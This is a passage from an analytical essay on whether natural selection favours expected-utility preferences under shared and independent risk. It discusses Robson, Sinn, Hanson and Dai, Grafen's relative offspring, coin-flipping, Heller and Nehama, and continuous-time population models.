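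But a type that always chooses A grows by a factor of 3 per generation, and a type that always chooses B grows by a factor of 4.75. If the two types start out equal in number, the B type is normally about 99 times as numerous after ten generations. The B type would still grow faster if the better prize in B fell from 8.5 to anything above 5.

No way of weighting the outcomes can make the individual's rule match selection's ranking. In a third option, C, each individual tosses its own coin for nine offspring or one. Selection ranks C highest, with a growth factor of 5, then B with 4.75, then A with 3. An individual that looks only at its own prospects sees no difference between C and A, because both offer it an even chance of 9 or 1. It must therefore rank B above both, below both or equal to both, whereas selection ranks B between them.

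This argument applies to any rule whose only input is a list of the individual's own prizes and probabilities. Expected utility theory is one such rule, but the non-expected utility theories that Okasha discusses have the same defect if they work from the same list. They distort the probabilities of 9 and 1 equally for A and C. The individual would also need to know who else wins when it wins.

Whether choosing B is irrational depends on what the individual wants. Okasha points out that Robson's argument assumes utility depends only on the individual's own number of offspring, and that the conflict can disappear if utility depends on their relative number of offspring instead.

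### Logarithmic utility under purely shared risk

Shared risk does lead back to expected utility in one case, when all the risk is shared. Selection then favours the type that maximises the expected logarithm of its number of offspring, which is an expected utility with the logarithm as the utility function. Sinn and Alfons Weichenrieder argued for this result in 1993, and Sinn proved a strong form of it in 2003.

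The proof compares a type that maximises the expected logarithm of its growth factor with any type that falls short by at least a fixed amount, γ, per generation. After T generations, the expected gap between the logarithms of their population sizes is at least γT, apart from any difference at the start. Chance can close the gap, but because generations are independent, the variance of the gap grows only in proportion to T. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the probability that a random quantity is far from its mean, then implies that the probability of the gap having closed is at most a constant divided by T. (Sinn states the bound on variance for the growth factors, but the proof needs it for their logarithms.) For the safe and the risky foragers, this bound is less than 5 per cent after a hundred generations, and the exact probability is far smaller.

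Sinn proves that, with a probability approaching certainty, the type competing with the logarithmic one shrinks towards zero as a share of the population. This is a stronger result than showing only that the logarithmic type is probably the larger of the two, because the other type could then still keep a steady 40 per cent.

An animal with logarithmic utility for offspring values the gamble on 9 or 1 offspring as much as three for certain. It also refuses any gamble that might leave it with none, however small the chance, because the logarithm falls without limit as the number approaches zero. Refusing is right under shared risk, since one year without offspring ends the type. It would be a serious mistake if the risks were independent, like that of an animal that maximises its own chance of survival.

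When a choice involves both shared and individual risk, no utility function for one's own offspring gives the right answer, because the independence axiom fails. Suppose that option G gives everybody nine offspring or everybody one, depending on a single coin toss, and option S gives everybody four. Selection favours S, which has a long-run growth factor of 4, against 3 for G. Now suppose that each individual first tosses a coin of its own, leaving ten offspring on heads and getting G or S as before on tails. The independence axiom requires that S still be favoured. But selection now favours G, because the individuals who toss heads limit the type's losses in bad years. S gives a mean of 7 offspring every year, while G gives 9.5 in good years and 5.5 in bad ones, with a geometric mean of about 7.23.

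If the added coin is instead tossed once for everybody, the cushion disappears. The growth factors are then about 6.3 for S and 5.5 for G, so the order is the same as before. The choices that selection favours therefore satisfy the axiom when risk is purely shared or purely independent, but violate it when the two are combined.

Okasha complains that Sinn and Stearns were impressed by the case for logarithmic utility but did not mention that it holds only when all risk is shared. This is not quite fair to Sinn, who writes that individuals in a large gene pool can be nearly neutral towards independent risks. Sinn suggests that this could explain why people risk their lives for their community and leave most of their personal financial risks uninsured. But Sinn also concludes that evolved creatures can be expected to satisfy the independence axiom, and that Allais's counterexamples may matter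 only in the unnatural setting of the laboratory. That conclusion does not follow if the same creatures face both shared and independent risks.

Deriving utility for wealth from utility for offspring requires another assumption. Sinn assumes that the number of surviving offspring is proportional to wealth, which gives logarithmic utility for wealth. If extra wealth brings diminishing returns in offspring, the utility curve for wealth bends more sharply than the logarithm.

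### Hanson and Dai on the logarithm

Drawing on Robson's paper, the economist Robin Hanson (1997) predicted in a mailing-list message, *Evolved Preferences*, that people would show very little aversion to independent risks and strong, logarithmic aversion to risks that strike a whole population. He thought this might explain why people worry less about car accidents and heart attacks than about war, ecological collapse or a plague.

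Hanson returned to the idea on 5 December 2008 in a blog post, *Evolved Desires*, about what creatures would want in a distant future shaped by competition. He claimed that selection robustly favours preferences that are logarithmic in present success. His argument, which does not depend on Sinn's, concerns a creature that cares only about how much its lineage controls in a trillion years. Its final success is the product of its success in many short periods. According to Hanson, for a wide range of preferences about the final result, the preferences it should have about success in each period approach the logarithm as the number of periods grows.

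The post quotes an objection from the researcher Carl Shulman. The standard proofs concern endless repetition, in which any constant risk of extinction eventually wipes out a lineage, but a lineage can only ever control a limited amount. Shulman argued that a lineage should therefore value a 1 per cent chance of controlling everything as much as a certain 1 per cent share. Hanson replied that a single great contest is only one of many occasions on which a lineage could die out. Even if it were known to be the last, past selection could not have prepared creatures to treat it differently, because no earlier generation had faced a last contest and left descendants shaped by it.

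Wei Dai, a computer engineer, raised a different objection in the comments. Sinn's model, and apparently Hanson's, assumed that a risk remains perfectly shared however large the population becomes. Dai argued that one benefit of having more descendants is that they can spread across different regions and niches, so that no ordinary misfortune strikes them all. If a population splits whenever it reaches a certain size, and the parts then face independent risks, as individuals might, there is no longer a reason for caution about numbers of descendants. The only exceptions Dai could think of were events such as a huge asteroid impact, which cautious creatures would not have survived either.

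The force of this objection depends on how far the descendants spread. Suppose the risky foragers live in several areas, each with its own coin toss, and the survivors spread evenly across the areas after each generation. With one area the type multiplies by 3 per generation, with two by about 3.9, with four by about 4.5 and with ten by about 4.8. The penalty for shared risk never quite disappears, but with many areas a modest advantage in average offspring would outweigh it. However, a drought or an epidemic can hit many areas at once, and animals that rarely move between areas benefit less from having several.

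Hanson answered that any risk can be divided into a shared part and an independent part, and that it made sense to study the shared part alone because everybody agreed that creatures should be close to neutral about the independent part. The McNamara–Robson criterion supports the division, since the difference between states is the shared part and the differences among individuals within a state are the independent part. But the parts interact, as the example with options G and S shows, so attitudes worked out separately for each part don't determine how to rank a gamble that contains both.

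In the last comment of the exchange, Dai tested Hanson's mathematics with a numerical example. A creature lives through 3,000 periods and values its final population in proportion to its size. In each period it can leave 100 offspring for certain or take an even chance of leaving 1 or 1,000, and everyone who gambles in the same period gets the same result. Logarithmic preferences favour the sure 100, but always gambling gives an expected final population of at least 500³⁰⁰⁰, compared with 100³⁰⁰⁰ for always taking the sure 100.

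Dai is right about the mathematics. When the periods are independent, the expected value of the product is the product of the expected values, so this creature should maximise expected offspring in every period, however many periods there are. Similarly, if it values final numbers by their square root or any other power, it should maximise the expected value of that same power of offspring in each period, not the expected logarithm. Hanson's derivation therefore fails for a large and ordinary class of preferences.

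Sinn's theorem survives, as Dai acknowledged, because it describes the population that will almost certainly exist, not the expected population. Over 3,000 periods, the gamblers in Dai's example typically multiply by 1,000 half the time and reach a total of 10⁴⁵⁰⁰, while the safe players reach 10⁶⁰⁰⁰. The chance that the gamblers end up ahead is less than 1 in 10⁷⁰. A creature that cares about expected numbers should still gamble, even though safe players will almost certainly make up most of the population.

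Dai then changed the example so that the risk is shared in odd periods and independent in even ones. Selection would now favour creatures that use the logarithm in odd periods and simple averages in even ones. In nature the two kinds of risk do not alternate so regularly, so an evolved creature would need a utility function that changed with its estimate of how widely each risk was shared. Dai objected that this "abuses the concept of utility function beyond recognition". An investor, by contrast, has one utility function for income and uses it to judge each investment by how it moves with the others. Dai concluded that it makes more sense to say that evolution selects behavioural strategies, which would also fit the fact that people don't seem to care directly about how many descendants they have.

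The criterion assigns a number to a whole way of choosing, given how the fates of all who share it are linked. A utility function for offspring would have to assign a value to an outcome for one individual, which the criterion does not do.

### From geometric means to human caution

Okasha (2007), in *Rational Choice, Risk Aversion, And Evolution*, used results of this kind to explain why people are averse to risk. The explanation draws on diminishing returns and the penalty on variable reproduction, either of which can favour caution alone.

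In 2011 Okasha compared this pair with Allais's distinction between how much a person values the prizes and that person's attitude to risk. Gillespie's penalty for variance corresponds to Allais's idea that a cautious person considers the spread of utilities as well as their average.

The philosopher Armin Schulz replied in the same journal with *Risky business* (2008), in which he disagrees with Okasha about what evolutionary theory can tell us about human attitudes to risk. In a 2014 paper, Schulz examines the broader assumption, found in the work of Okasha and several others, that fitness and utility are fundamentally the same quantity. He aims to establish when the two can be connected.

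The part of Okasha's explanation that relies on variance fits poorly with most evidence of human risk aversion, which comes from gambles over money that affect one person. These risks are independent, and in a large population the geometric-mean principle gives no reason for caution about them. Diminishing returns could explain such caution without shared risk. Dai took this view of people's caution about wealth and doubted that people are averse to risk in numbers of descendants at all, but admitted he had no conclusive evidence.

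Other researchers give shared risk the larger role. According to MIT Sloan, Brennan and Lo found in later work with Zhang that different environments lead to different stable utility functions, and they regard shared risk as a more fundamental explanation of risk aversion.

Shared risk could still explain caution about private gambles if our ancestors could not tell shared risk from independent risk. Suppose the gamble on nine offspring or one is shared in half of all generations and independent in the other half. A type that always takes it grows by a factor of √(3 × 5), or about 3.9, per generation. If its members cannot tell which kind of generation they are in, they do best to choose any sure number of offspring above 3.9 over the gamble, even though the gamble averages 5. They will then be too cautious whenever the risk is independent.

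A type that could tell shared risks from independent ones would do better still. Given a choice between four offspring for certain and the gamble, it would play safe when the risk was shared and gamble when it was not, and would grow by a factor of about 4.5 per generation. If our ancestors had that ability, we would expect people today to be more afraid of risks that strike everybody than of equally large risks that strike one person at a time. Hanson's contrast between plagues and car accidents fits this prediction but does not test it, because wars and plagues differ from car accidents in many other ways, including how familiar they are and how much control people feel they have.

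## Can expected utility be recovered by counting offspring relative to others?

When some risks are shared and others are independent, no utility function over an animal's own number of offspring reproduces the choices that selection favours. The biologist Grafen argued in *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging* (1999) that reproduction should instead be measured by relative offspring, which is an individual's number of offspring divided by the population average in the same conditions.

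Suppose a population contains equal numbers of the safe foragers, who always raise five offspring each, and the risky foragers, who all raise nine each in a good year and one each in a bad year. In a good year the population average is 7, so a safe forager has 0.71 relative offspring and a risky one has 1.29. In a bad year the average is 3, and the figures are 1.67 and 0.33. Over the two kinds of year, the safe forager averages 1.19 relative offspring and the risky one 0.81, although the expected number of offspring is five for both.

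Grafen divides by the average because shares of a population always add up to the same total. One offspring in a population of ten is a tenth of it, while a thousand offspring in a population of a million are only a thousandth. Offspring are therefore worth more in years when other animals have few.

### From the logarithm to the ratio

Grafen's argument builds on McNamara's model, in which each animal chooses an action before it knows the state of the environment. A type may choose at random, for example taking one action 30 per cent of the time and another 70 per cent. The model also assumes that if mutations can produce two ways of choosing, another mutation can produce any random mixture of them. Grafen admits that this assumption is untrue but thinks it is often reasonable to make it.

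Let r*(s) be the mean number of offspring in state s for the type that selection favours, the one with the highest expected logarithm of r(s). Once this type has taken over, r*(s) is also the population average. Now consider a mutant that nearly always behaves like the favoured type but follows some other strategy with a small probability ε. If the other strategy yields r(s) offspring on average in state s, the mutant's mean is r*(s) + ε(r(s) − r*(s)). For small ε, its expected logarithm differs from the favoured type's by approximately ε times

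p(s₁)r(s₁)/r*(s₁) + p(s₂)r(s₂)/r*(s₂) + … − 1.

This quantity cannot be positive, because no type has a higher expected logarithm than the favoured one. So when the favoured type makes up the population, its strategy yields exactly 1 expected relative offspring, and no other strategy yields more.

The converse also holds. Because the logarithm is concave, the average of log(r/r*) is at most the logarithm of the average of r/r*. If every strategy has an average r/r* of 1 or less, then none has a higher expected logarithm than the favoured type. The type with the highest geometric mean of offspring is therefore also the type with the highest arithmetic mean of offspring relative to itself.

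Expected relative offspring are linear in the probabilities, as expected utility requires. If an individual's utility is its number of offspring divided by r*(s), the strategy that selection favours maximises its expected utility. Grafen extends the result to animals with partial information, such as an unreliable sign of a wet year. Selection then favours maximising expected relative offspring given that information, much as a decision theorist would recommend.

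We can also divide the probabilities, rather than the offspring, by r*(s). If we replace each p(s) with a weight proportional to p(s)/r*(s), the same strategy maximises the weighted average of ordinary offspring. The weights are higher than the probabilities for states in which the population does badly and lower for states in which it does well. This reweighting is part of Okasha's case for linking evolution to non-expected utility theory.

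I think the formula is weak evidence for that. In many non-expected utility theories, the weight of a prize depends on how good it is or how it ranks among the others, which violates the independence axiom. McNamara's weights depend on the state of the environment and are the same for every option, as long as the population averages stay fixed. An animal that used them would look like an expected-utility maximiser with slightly pessimistic beliefs about the environment.

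### Robson's two options with a random choice

In Robson's example, individuals can take a shared gamble on nine offspring or one, or an independent gamble on 8.5 or one. A type that always takes the independent gamble outgrows one that always takes the shared gamble, but a type that occasionally takes the shared gamble outgrows both.

A type that takes the shared gamble with probability q averages 4.75 + 4.25q offspring in good years and 4.75 − 3.75q in bad ones. The product of these averages is highest when q is about 0.075. The table compares populations in which different shares of the animals take the shared gamble.

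| Share taking the shared gamble | Population average, good year | Population average, bad year | Expected relative offspring, shared gamble | Expected relative offspring, independent gamble | Long-run growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.75 | 4.75 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 4.750 |
| 7.5% | 5.07 | 4.47 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.759 |
| 20% | 5.60 | 4.00 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 4.733 |
| 100% | 9.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.64 | 3.000 |

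When nobody takes the shared gamble, an animal maximising its expected offspring relative to others should take it, because it gives 1.05, against 1.00 for the independent gamble. When a fifth of the population takes the shared gamble, the independent one is better. When 7.5 per cent take it, the two are equally good, so no animal has a reason to switch. The reweighted probabilities of good and bad years are then about 47 and 53 per cent, instead of 50 each, and with these weights both gambles are worth 4.75 offspring.

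The economist Curry (2001), in *Decision making under uncertainty and the evolution of interdependent preferences*, treats the choice between options as a game because the value of each option depends on what everybody else chooses. If individuals want many offspring relative to the average, only one distribution of actions is a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing their own choice. Curry shows that selection also favours this distribution. He takes the result as support for the evolution of interdependent preferences, in which how much people value their own outcome depends on others' outcomes.

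So the individual is an expected-utility maximiser again, but it is indifferent between the two gambles and any random mixture of them. The expected utility of a mixture is always the weighted average of the expected utilities of its parts, so a mixture can never be better than its best part. Selection, however, strictly favours the type that randomises in the right proportion, because offspring are averaged within a year before logarithms are taken across years. Mixing gives a higher average than the shared gamble alone in a bad year, and a higher average than the independent gamble alone in a good year.

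Two strategies can have equal expected relative offspring even when selection favours one of them. In a population at the optimum, a mutant that always takes the shared gamble has exactly 1 expected relative offspring, like everybody else. Yet while it is rare, its share of the population multiplies by about 1.78 in a good year and 0.22 in a bad one. These factors average 1, but their geometric mean is 0.63, so the mutant almost certainly disappears. Grafen at one point infers that strategies with equal mean relative offspring are selectively neutral. This is true in his example, because the strategies there have the same average in every state, but it is false in general.

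Expected relative offspring can therefore be used to identify the population that no mutant can invade, but not to rank whole types by how fast they grow. They also fail to identify the winner if no mutation can produce a random mixture. For example, if animals must either always or never take the shared gamble, selection favours never taking it, even though a lone animal that took it in a population of animals that never do would expect 1.05 relative offspring.

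### Adaptive coin-flipping

William Cooper and Robert Kaplan studied the advantage of randomising in 1982 under the name "adaptive coin-flipping". Cooper (2013), in *How Portfolio Theory Parallels Evolutionary Biology and Predicts Design by Coin-flipping*, explains it with rabbits that cannot foresee whether the winter will be snowy. A white population triples in a snowy winter and stays the same size in a snowless one, while a dark population does the reverse. Over ten winters, five of them snowy, either population grows 243-fold. A population that is half white and half dark at the start of every winter doubles each winter and grows 1,024-fold.

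The difficulty is keeping the population half white and half dark. If coat colour were strictly inherited, one snowy winter would leave three white rabbits for every dark one, and the next generation would start from the wrong mixture. Cooper's solution is that every rabbit inherits the same 50 per cent chance of either colour, and a chance event during development determines which it gets. Behaviour could be randomised in the same way if animals instinctively acted on a random cue in the environment.

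A mixture can grow faster than either colour alone, even when one colour is worse. If dark rabbits merely double in snowless winters, the best mixture is 75 per cent white and 25 per cent dark. Over the same ten winters, this mixture grows 298-fold, compared with 243-fold for white alone and 32-fold for dark alone. Cooper considers the dark rabbits losers of a forced gamble, who accept worse prospects for the good of the population, and calls this "coin-flipping altruism".

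Grafen rejects this description, and Cooper's example shows why. A white rabbit expects 2 offspring and a dark one only 1.5. But the population grows by a factor of 2.5 in snowy winters and 1.25 in snowless ones, and a dark rabbit has its two offspring in snowless winters, when each counts for more relative to the population. Both colours have exactly 1 expected relative offspring. Grafen says that an offspring produced for a rare event is unlikely to see that event, but its success if the event occurs is large enough to compensate exactly.

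Grafen also criticises the biologists' term "bet-hedging" for suggesting that each individual should reduce the variation in its own number of offspring. In his example, some young survive only in wet years and others only in dry ones, and the two kinds of year are equally likely. A mother can divide her effort equally between the two kinds of young, or toss a coin and put everything into one kind. Tossing a coin makes her own success much more variable, but in an infinite population the two strategies have the same average success in every year, so selection favours neither. Selection depends on whether the type as a whole has young suited to both kinds of year.

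Brennan and Lo apply the same mathematics to a well-known human habit, probability matching. People who guess the tosses of a biased coin often guess each side about as often as it comes up, though they would be right more often if they always guessed the likelier side. In Brennan and Lo's example, action *a* yields three offspring in 60 per cent of generations and none otherwise, and action *b* yields three offspring exactly when *a* yields none. Always choosing *a* gives an individual the highest expected number of offspring, 1.8, but a type that always chooses *a* dies out in the first generation in which *a* yields none. The type that grows fastest matches the probabilities, choosing *a* 60 per cent of the time and *b* 40 per cent.

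Brennan and Lo derive the conditions under which selection favours exact matching. The best proportions depend on how many offspring each action yields as well as on how often it succeeds. In Cooper's second example, the best mixture is 75 to 25 even though the two kinds of winter are equally common. If the risks in that example were independent, everybody should choose *a* instead of randomising. The model therefore explains how a tendency to match could have evolved, but only if the risk is shared, and someone guessing coin tosses in a laboratory does not share the result with all their relatives.

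Brennan and Lo find randomising hard to reconcile with expected utility theory. Counting offspring relative to others only partly reconciles the two. When the population splits 60 to 40 between the actions, both yield 1 expected relative offspring, so an expected-utility maximiser may randomise in that proportion but may equally well choose *a* every time.

### Could an animal keep count?

Okasha accepts that, in theory, expected utility is restored if creatures maximise their offspring relative to others, but doubts that evolution could have produced creatures with this goal. An animal would have to know how many offspring the rest of the population has as well as its own. Okasha thinks this is cognitively demanding at the very least and probably impossible for most organisms. The best selection could do may have been to produce creatures that care about their own offspring, or about food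 and sex. In that case we should expect them to violate expected utility.

He compares this with cooperation among relatives. Someone who cares only about their own payoff will defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by letting the other down. If the players are kin, selection can favour cooperation, and it can do so by making relatives care about each other rather than by making them irrational. Changing what people want could also solve the problem of shared risk, but an animal can recognise its sister far more easily than it can estimate the average success of a population.

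This demand can be reduced. If conditions have been stable for many generations, r*(s) is stable too, and selection could in principle build the weights into the animal. In Robson's example, an animal that valued an offspring in a bad year at 1.13 offspring in a good year would compare the options correctly without counting other animals' offspring. But fixed weights could not keep the proportions right. If too many animals happened to take the shared gamble, an animal with fixed weights would still be indifferent, whereas one that tracked the actual averages would switch to the independent gamble.

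Alternatively, animals may respond to a cue for whether a risk is shared. In his review *Agents and Goals in Evolution, by Samir Okasha*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch describes a speculation by Robson and the economist Larry Samuelson that people use control as such a cue. Risks beyond anybody's control tend to be shared, so people may have evolved to fear them more than risks they can partly control. Birch thinks experiments are needed to find out how often animals can influence which kind of risk they face, and what they choose when they can.

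### When new descriptions save the axioms too easily

According to Okasha, Robson and Curry reach opposite conclusions because Robson defines the prizes as numbers of offspring, while Curry defines them as numbers of offspring relative to the average. Okasha takes this to illustrate the familiar point that a theorist can often remove an apparent irrationality by describing the options in more detail. This is open to Hodgson's complaint that any behaviour fits some utility function.

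Someone who chooses tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea violates transitivity. A theorist can remove the violation by treating "tea when the alternative was coffee" and "tea when the alternative was juice" as different prizes. But the theory then predicts nothing, because the same kind of redescription would accommodate any other choice the person might have made.

This objection does not apply to relative offspring, at least if the theorist specifies the population in advance. Relative offspring can be measured, and Grafen derives them from a model of selection without first observing anyone's choices. The claim that creatures maximise expected relative offspring also rules out some choices. Such a creature must be indifferent to independent risk in its own offspring when the population average is known. It must also take Robson's shared gamble if none of its neighbours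 do, and refuse it if a fifth of them do, whereas a creature whose utility depends only on its own offspring would ignore its neighbours. Experiments on people's concern for others' outcomes test a related idea, but with money instead of offspring. The claim would not rule out particular choices if the theorist could decide afterwards whether a creature compares itself with its species, its neighbours or its cousins.

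The earlier violation of the independence axiom shows what the new description achieves and what it leaves unexplained. Option G gave everybody nine offspring or everybody one, and option S gave everybody four. Selection favoured S over G, but it favoured G over S when each individual also tossed a separate coin, which gave ten offspring on heads and left the option's outcome in place on tails. If types can mix the two options, the fastest-growing type takes G about 27 per cent of the time without the coin and about 93 per cent with it.

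An animal that counts its offspring relative to the population's average is indifferent between G and S both with and without the added coin, so its preference does not reverse and the axiom holds. At each of the two optima, the population's average in a good year is five thirds of its average in a bad year, and at that ratio G and S are equal in value. The coin raises the average in every kind of year, so more animals have to take G before the averages reach this ratio.

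But an observer would see 27 per cent of animals gamble in one situation and 93 per cent in the other, and the individual's preferences at the optimum do not explain the difference. We would have to explain it by the game among individuals or by an inherited tendency to randomise. One could add a taste for the right amount of randomising to the utility function, so that "nine offspring after choosing at random" became a prize of its own, but that really would be the same trick as with the tea and coffee.

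### A conflict between gene and organism

Birch reports that Okasha takes a firmer position in his 2018 book than in his 2011 paper. In the book, Okasha argues that many supposed examples of evolved irrationality disappear once we choose a suitable utility function, such as one that includes harm to relatives or a dislike of inequality, or describe the options more carefully. He makes an exception for shared risk, where, according to Birch, no utility function can reconcile the evolved preferences with standard theory.

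That claim is too strong if utility can depend on other animals' offspring, as Okasha himself had allowed in 2011. It is correct if utility depends only on one's own offspring, and it is also correct for a strict preference for randomising.

Birch responds that these cases involve a subtle conflict of interest between an organism and its genes. An influential investor with shares in several companies might fear a crisis that would hit the whole country, and so persuade the companies to move abroad. The move is costly and risky for each company, but it means that they no longer all fail together. We would naturally say that the investor's interests conflict with those of each company. In the same way, a gene with many bearers benefits if each of them gives up some expected offspring to turn a shared risk into an independent one.

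The comparison shows why selection can favour a gamble that looks worse to everyone who takes it. Whether selection then conflicts with the organism's interest depends on what we count as that interest. Birch takes it to be the organism's own expected number of offspring, and by that measure an animal that takes Robson's independent gamble gives up a quarter of an offspring. By Grafen's measure it gives up nothing, because both gambles offer 1 expected relative offspring at the optimum. But by that measure the animal also has no reason to take the shared gamble 7.5 per cent of the time rather than always or never. The right proportion benefits the type, and no individual is better off for contributing to it. I think Birch's gene's-eye view can explain this proportion when the individual's view cannot, even though there is no real conflict.

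### Many utility functions instead of one

Natural selection could also produce the right proportions without any animal choosing at random. In *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (2023), the economist Yuval Heller and the computer scientist Ilan Nehama propose that individuals differ in how averse they are to shared risk. Each individual makes definite choices, with the less averse taking gambles that the more averse refuse.

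Suppose everybody can either have one offspring for certain or take a gamble that gives everyone who takes it 4 or 0.25 offspring, with equal probability. If they all choose the certain option, the population stays the same size. If they all gamble, its long-run growth factor is √(4 × 0.25), which is also 1. If half of them gamble, the average number of offspring is 2.5 in good years and 0.625 in bad ones, and the growth factor is 1.25. A population whose members all have the same preferences and always choose the same way cannot grow this fast.

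Heller and Nehama prove that nobody in the population should gamble if the safe option is at least as good as the gamble's arithmetic mean, and that everybody should if it is no better than the harmonic mean, which is the reciprocal of the average reciprocal. Between these limits, only part of the population should gamble. For a gamble on one offspring or five, the limits are 3 and about 1.67. If the safe option is two offspring, two thirds of the population should gamble.

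The two limits follow from counting offspring relative to others. When everybody plays safe, the first animal to gamble gains if the gamble's arithmetic mean exceeds the safe number. When everybody gambles, an animal that switches to the safe option has relative offspring equal to the safe number divided by five in good years and by one in bad years. The average of these two ratios exceeds 1 exactly when the safe number is above the gamble's harmonic mean.

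In the best population, therefore, the boldest individual finds a shared gamble as good as getting its arithmetic mean for certain, the most cautious finds it only as good as getting its harmonic mean for certain, and everyone else is in between. The boldest and the most cautious both maximise expected utility. The boldest has a straight utility curve, and the most cautious has a utility of −1/x for x offspring.

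The individuals in between must not maximise expected utility if the population is to do as well as possible. Heller and Nehama show that the median individual prefers three offspring for certain to a 75 per cent chance of 1.5 and a 25 per cent chance of 20. But if each option is offered with only a 50 per cent chance, and some much better gamble, the same in both cases, takes the other 50 per cent, the preference reverses, which violates the independence axiom.

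Heller and Nehama then looked for a simpler population that does almost as well. They gave every individual constant relative risk aversion, so that multiplying all of a gamble's prizes by the same number would not change the individual's attitude to it. A coefficient measures how cautious each individual is, with 0 giving a straight utility curve, 1 the logarithm and 2 the curve −1/x. All of these individuals maximise expected utility. In a simulation, Heller and Nehama gave different populations 10.7 million random choices between a safe option and a shared gamble, and compared their growth with the best possible. A population with only logarithmic utility fell short by 2.1 per cent per generation, and one in which everybody was indifferent to risk fell short by 7.7 per cent. When the coefficients were spread evenly between 0 and 2, the shortfall was only 0.14 per cent.

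In the choice between two offspring and a gamble on one or five, just over 67 per cent of this last population would gamble, very close to the ideal two thirds. The population is also close to the ideal in Robson's example. If its members value the independent gamble at its mean of 4.75, about 6.6 per cent prefer the shared gamble, compared with the ideal 7.5 per cent.

Heller and Nehama argue that this arrangement is more plausible than having everyone maximise relative offspring, because individuals do not need to know what the rest of the population is doing. They conjecture that gaining the last 0.14 per cent would take more mental effort than it was worth, though they do not model that effort formally.

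Individuals in Heller and Nehama's model do need to know which risks are shared, because the model assumes that everyone is indifferent to independent risk and that only attitudes to shared risk vary. An individual who treats an independent gamble between 8.5 offspring and one as equivalent to 4.75 for certain, but is cautious about a shared gamble between nine and one, is not maximising the expected utility of its own number of offspring. Its utility function applies instead to the average number of offspring in each state of the environment. Heller and Nehama have therefore redescribed the outcomes, as Curry does, but their version demands less of the animal.

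The model also covers only one shared gamble at a time. If animals can choose among several food sources, each with its own shared risk, they need another rule for dividing themselves among the sources. Heller and Nehama leave this for later work.

Heller and Nehama cite a study of life insurance by Martin Halek and Joseph Eisenhauer as evidence that people differ in the way the model predicts. About 80 per cent of people in the study had coefficients between 0 and 2. The match is encouraging but loose, because the model is about offspring rather than money. Heller and Nehama acknowledge that if extra consumption brings diminishing returns in offspring, people should be more cautious about consumption than the model's range implies.

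The mechanism also requires that differences in caution are not inherited, so a strong resemblance between parents and children in their attitudes to shared risk would count against it. In the model, bold and cautious individuals have the same genes, and chance determines which of them become bold. If boldness passed from parent to child, a run of good years would fill the population with bold individuals just before a bad year, as a snowy winter would fill Cooper's population with white rabbits.

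## How do life cycles, inherited luck and group size change the answer?

The models of shared risk so far assume that all animals breed at the same moment and then die, so the population grows in jumps. But humans and many other animals have young over many years, and their generations overlap. Robatto and Szentes (2017), in *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, instead let births and deaths occur continuously. In their model, selection no longer penalises shared fluctuations in birth and death rates.

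### Growth rates instead of growth factors

Suppose that the members of a type give birth at the rate b and die at the rate d, whatever their age. The type then grows at the rate r = b − d, and in a time t it multiplies by exp(rt), where exp(x) is the number e raised to the power x. Now let everybody share conditions that switch between a good state, with growth rate r₁, and a bad one, with growth rate r₂. If the good state lasts for a total time T₁ and the bad state for T₂, the type multiplies by

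exp(r₁T₁) × exp(r₂T₂) = exp(r₁T₁ + r₂T₂).

If each state prevails half the time, the long-run growth rate is (r₁ + r₂)/2, the arithmetic mean. A type that grows by 8 per cent a year in good spells and 2 per cent in bad ones grows as fast in the long run as a type that always grows by 5 per cent.

*Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations* (Robson and Samuelson, 2019) shows that this is consistent with the result for separate generations. For the foragers who all raise nine offspring or all raise one, growth by a factor of 9 corresponds to a rate of about 2.2 per generation, and growth by a factor of 1 to a rate of zero. The average rate is 1.1, which corresponds to a factor of 3, the same geometric mean as before. The gamble therefore matches steady growth at the average rate but does worse than steady growth by the average factor, which is 5.

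The answer therefore depends on which steady alternative the animal could have had. If food determines how many young an animal raises in a season, and the young cannot breed until the next season, a steady supply of the average amount of food makes the number of its descendants grow by the average factor each season. If food determines the birth rate and the young breed at once, the same supply makes that number grow at the average rate.

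In the second case, an animal that eats c units of food a day has a birth rate of u(c). If it has a probability p of eating c₁ and otherwise eats c₂, its type's average birth rate is pu(c₁) + (1 − p)u(c₂), whether the risk is shared or independent. So u serves as a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function for both kinds of risk.

Robatto and Szentes reach a different conclusion about disasters that kill part of a population at once. In an interview with the Wisconsin School of Business, Robatto gave earthquakes and floods as examples of such disasters, and changes in food and water supplies as examples of milder fluctuations. Suppose a flood comes once every ten years on average and kills half the population. If the same deaths were spread independently over time, they would lower the growth rate by 5 percentage points a year. The floods lower it by 6.9 points, a tenth of the natural logarithm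 of 2. If each flood kills 90% of the population, the floods lower the growth rate by 23 points, compared with 9 for independent deaths.

No utility function for an animal's own survival can distinguish shared deaths from independent ones, because each animal's prospects are the same in both cases. So expected utility over an animal's own births still works when there are shared fluctuations in birth and death rates, provided that age makes no difference, but it fails when there are shared disasters.

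### Waiting to grow up

Age does make a difference, because no animal breeds from the moment of its birth. Demographers calculate the growth of a population with different ages from the Euler–Lotka equation. Let p(a) be the chance of surviving to age a, m(a) the birth rate at that age, and λ the population's growth rate. Then

1 = ∫ exp(−λa) p(a) m(a) da,

where the integral runs over all ages. Without the term exp(−λa), the integral would be an individual's expected number of offspring over its lifetime. The extra term discounts offspring born late in a parent's life, because the population has grown in the meantime and each newcomer is a smaller part of it. The growth rate is the value of λ at which the discounted total is exactly one.

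If an animal has all its offspring, R of them, at a single age M, the equation becomes 1 = R exp(−λM), so λ = (log R)/M. The growth rate λ again depends on the logarithm of the number of offspring, even though time is continuous. Extra offspring born in a good spell cannot multiply until they are old enough to breed, so this delay has the same effect as the gap between separate generations.

Robson and Samuelson also consider a less extreme life history, with numbers loosely based on poorer modern societies. A woman has no children before the age of 15 and then has 0.1 daughters a year. For simplicity, she never stops having children and nobody dies (a constant death rate would lower every growth rate by the same amount). The equation becomes λ exp(15λ) = 0.1, which gives a population growth rate λ of 4.84 per cent a year.

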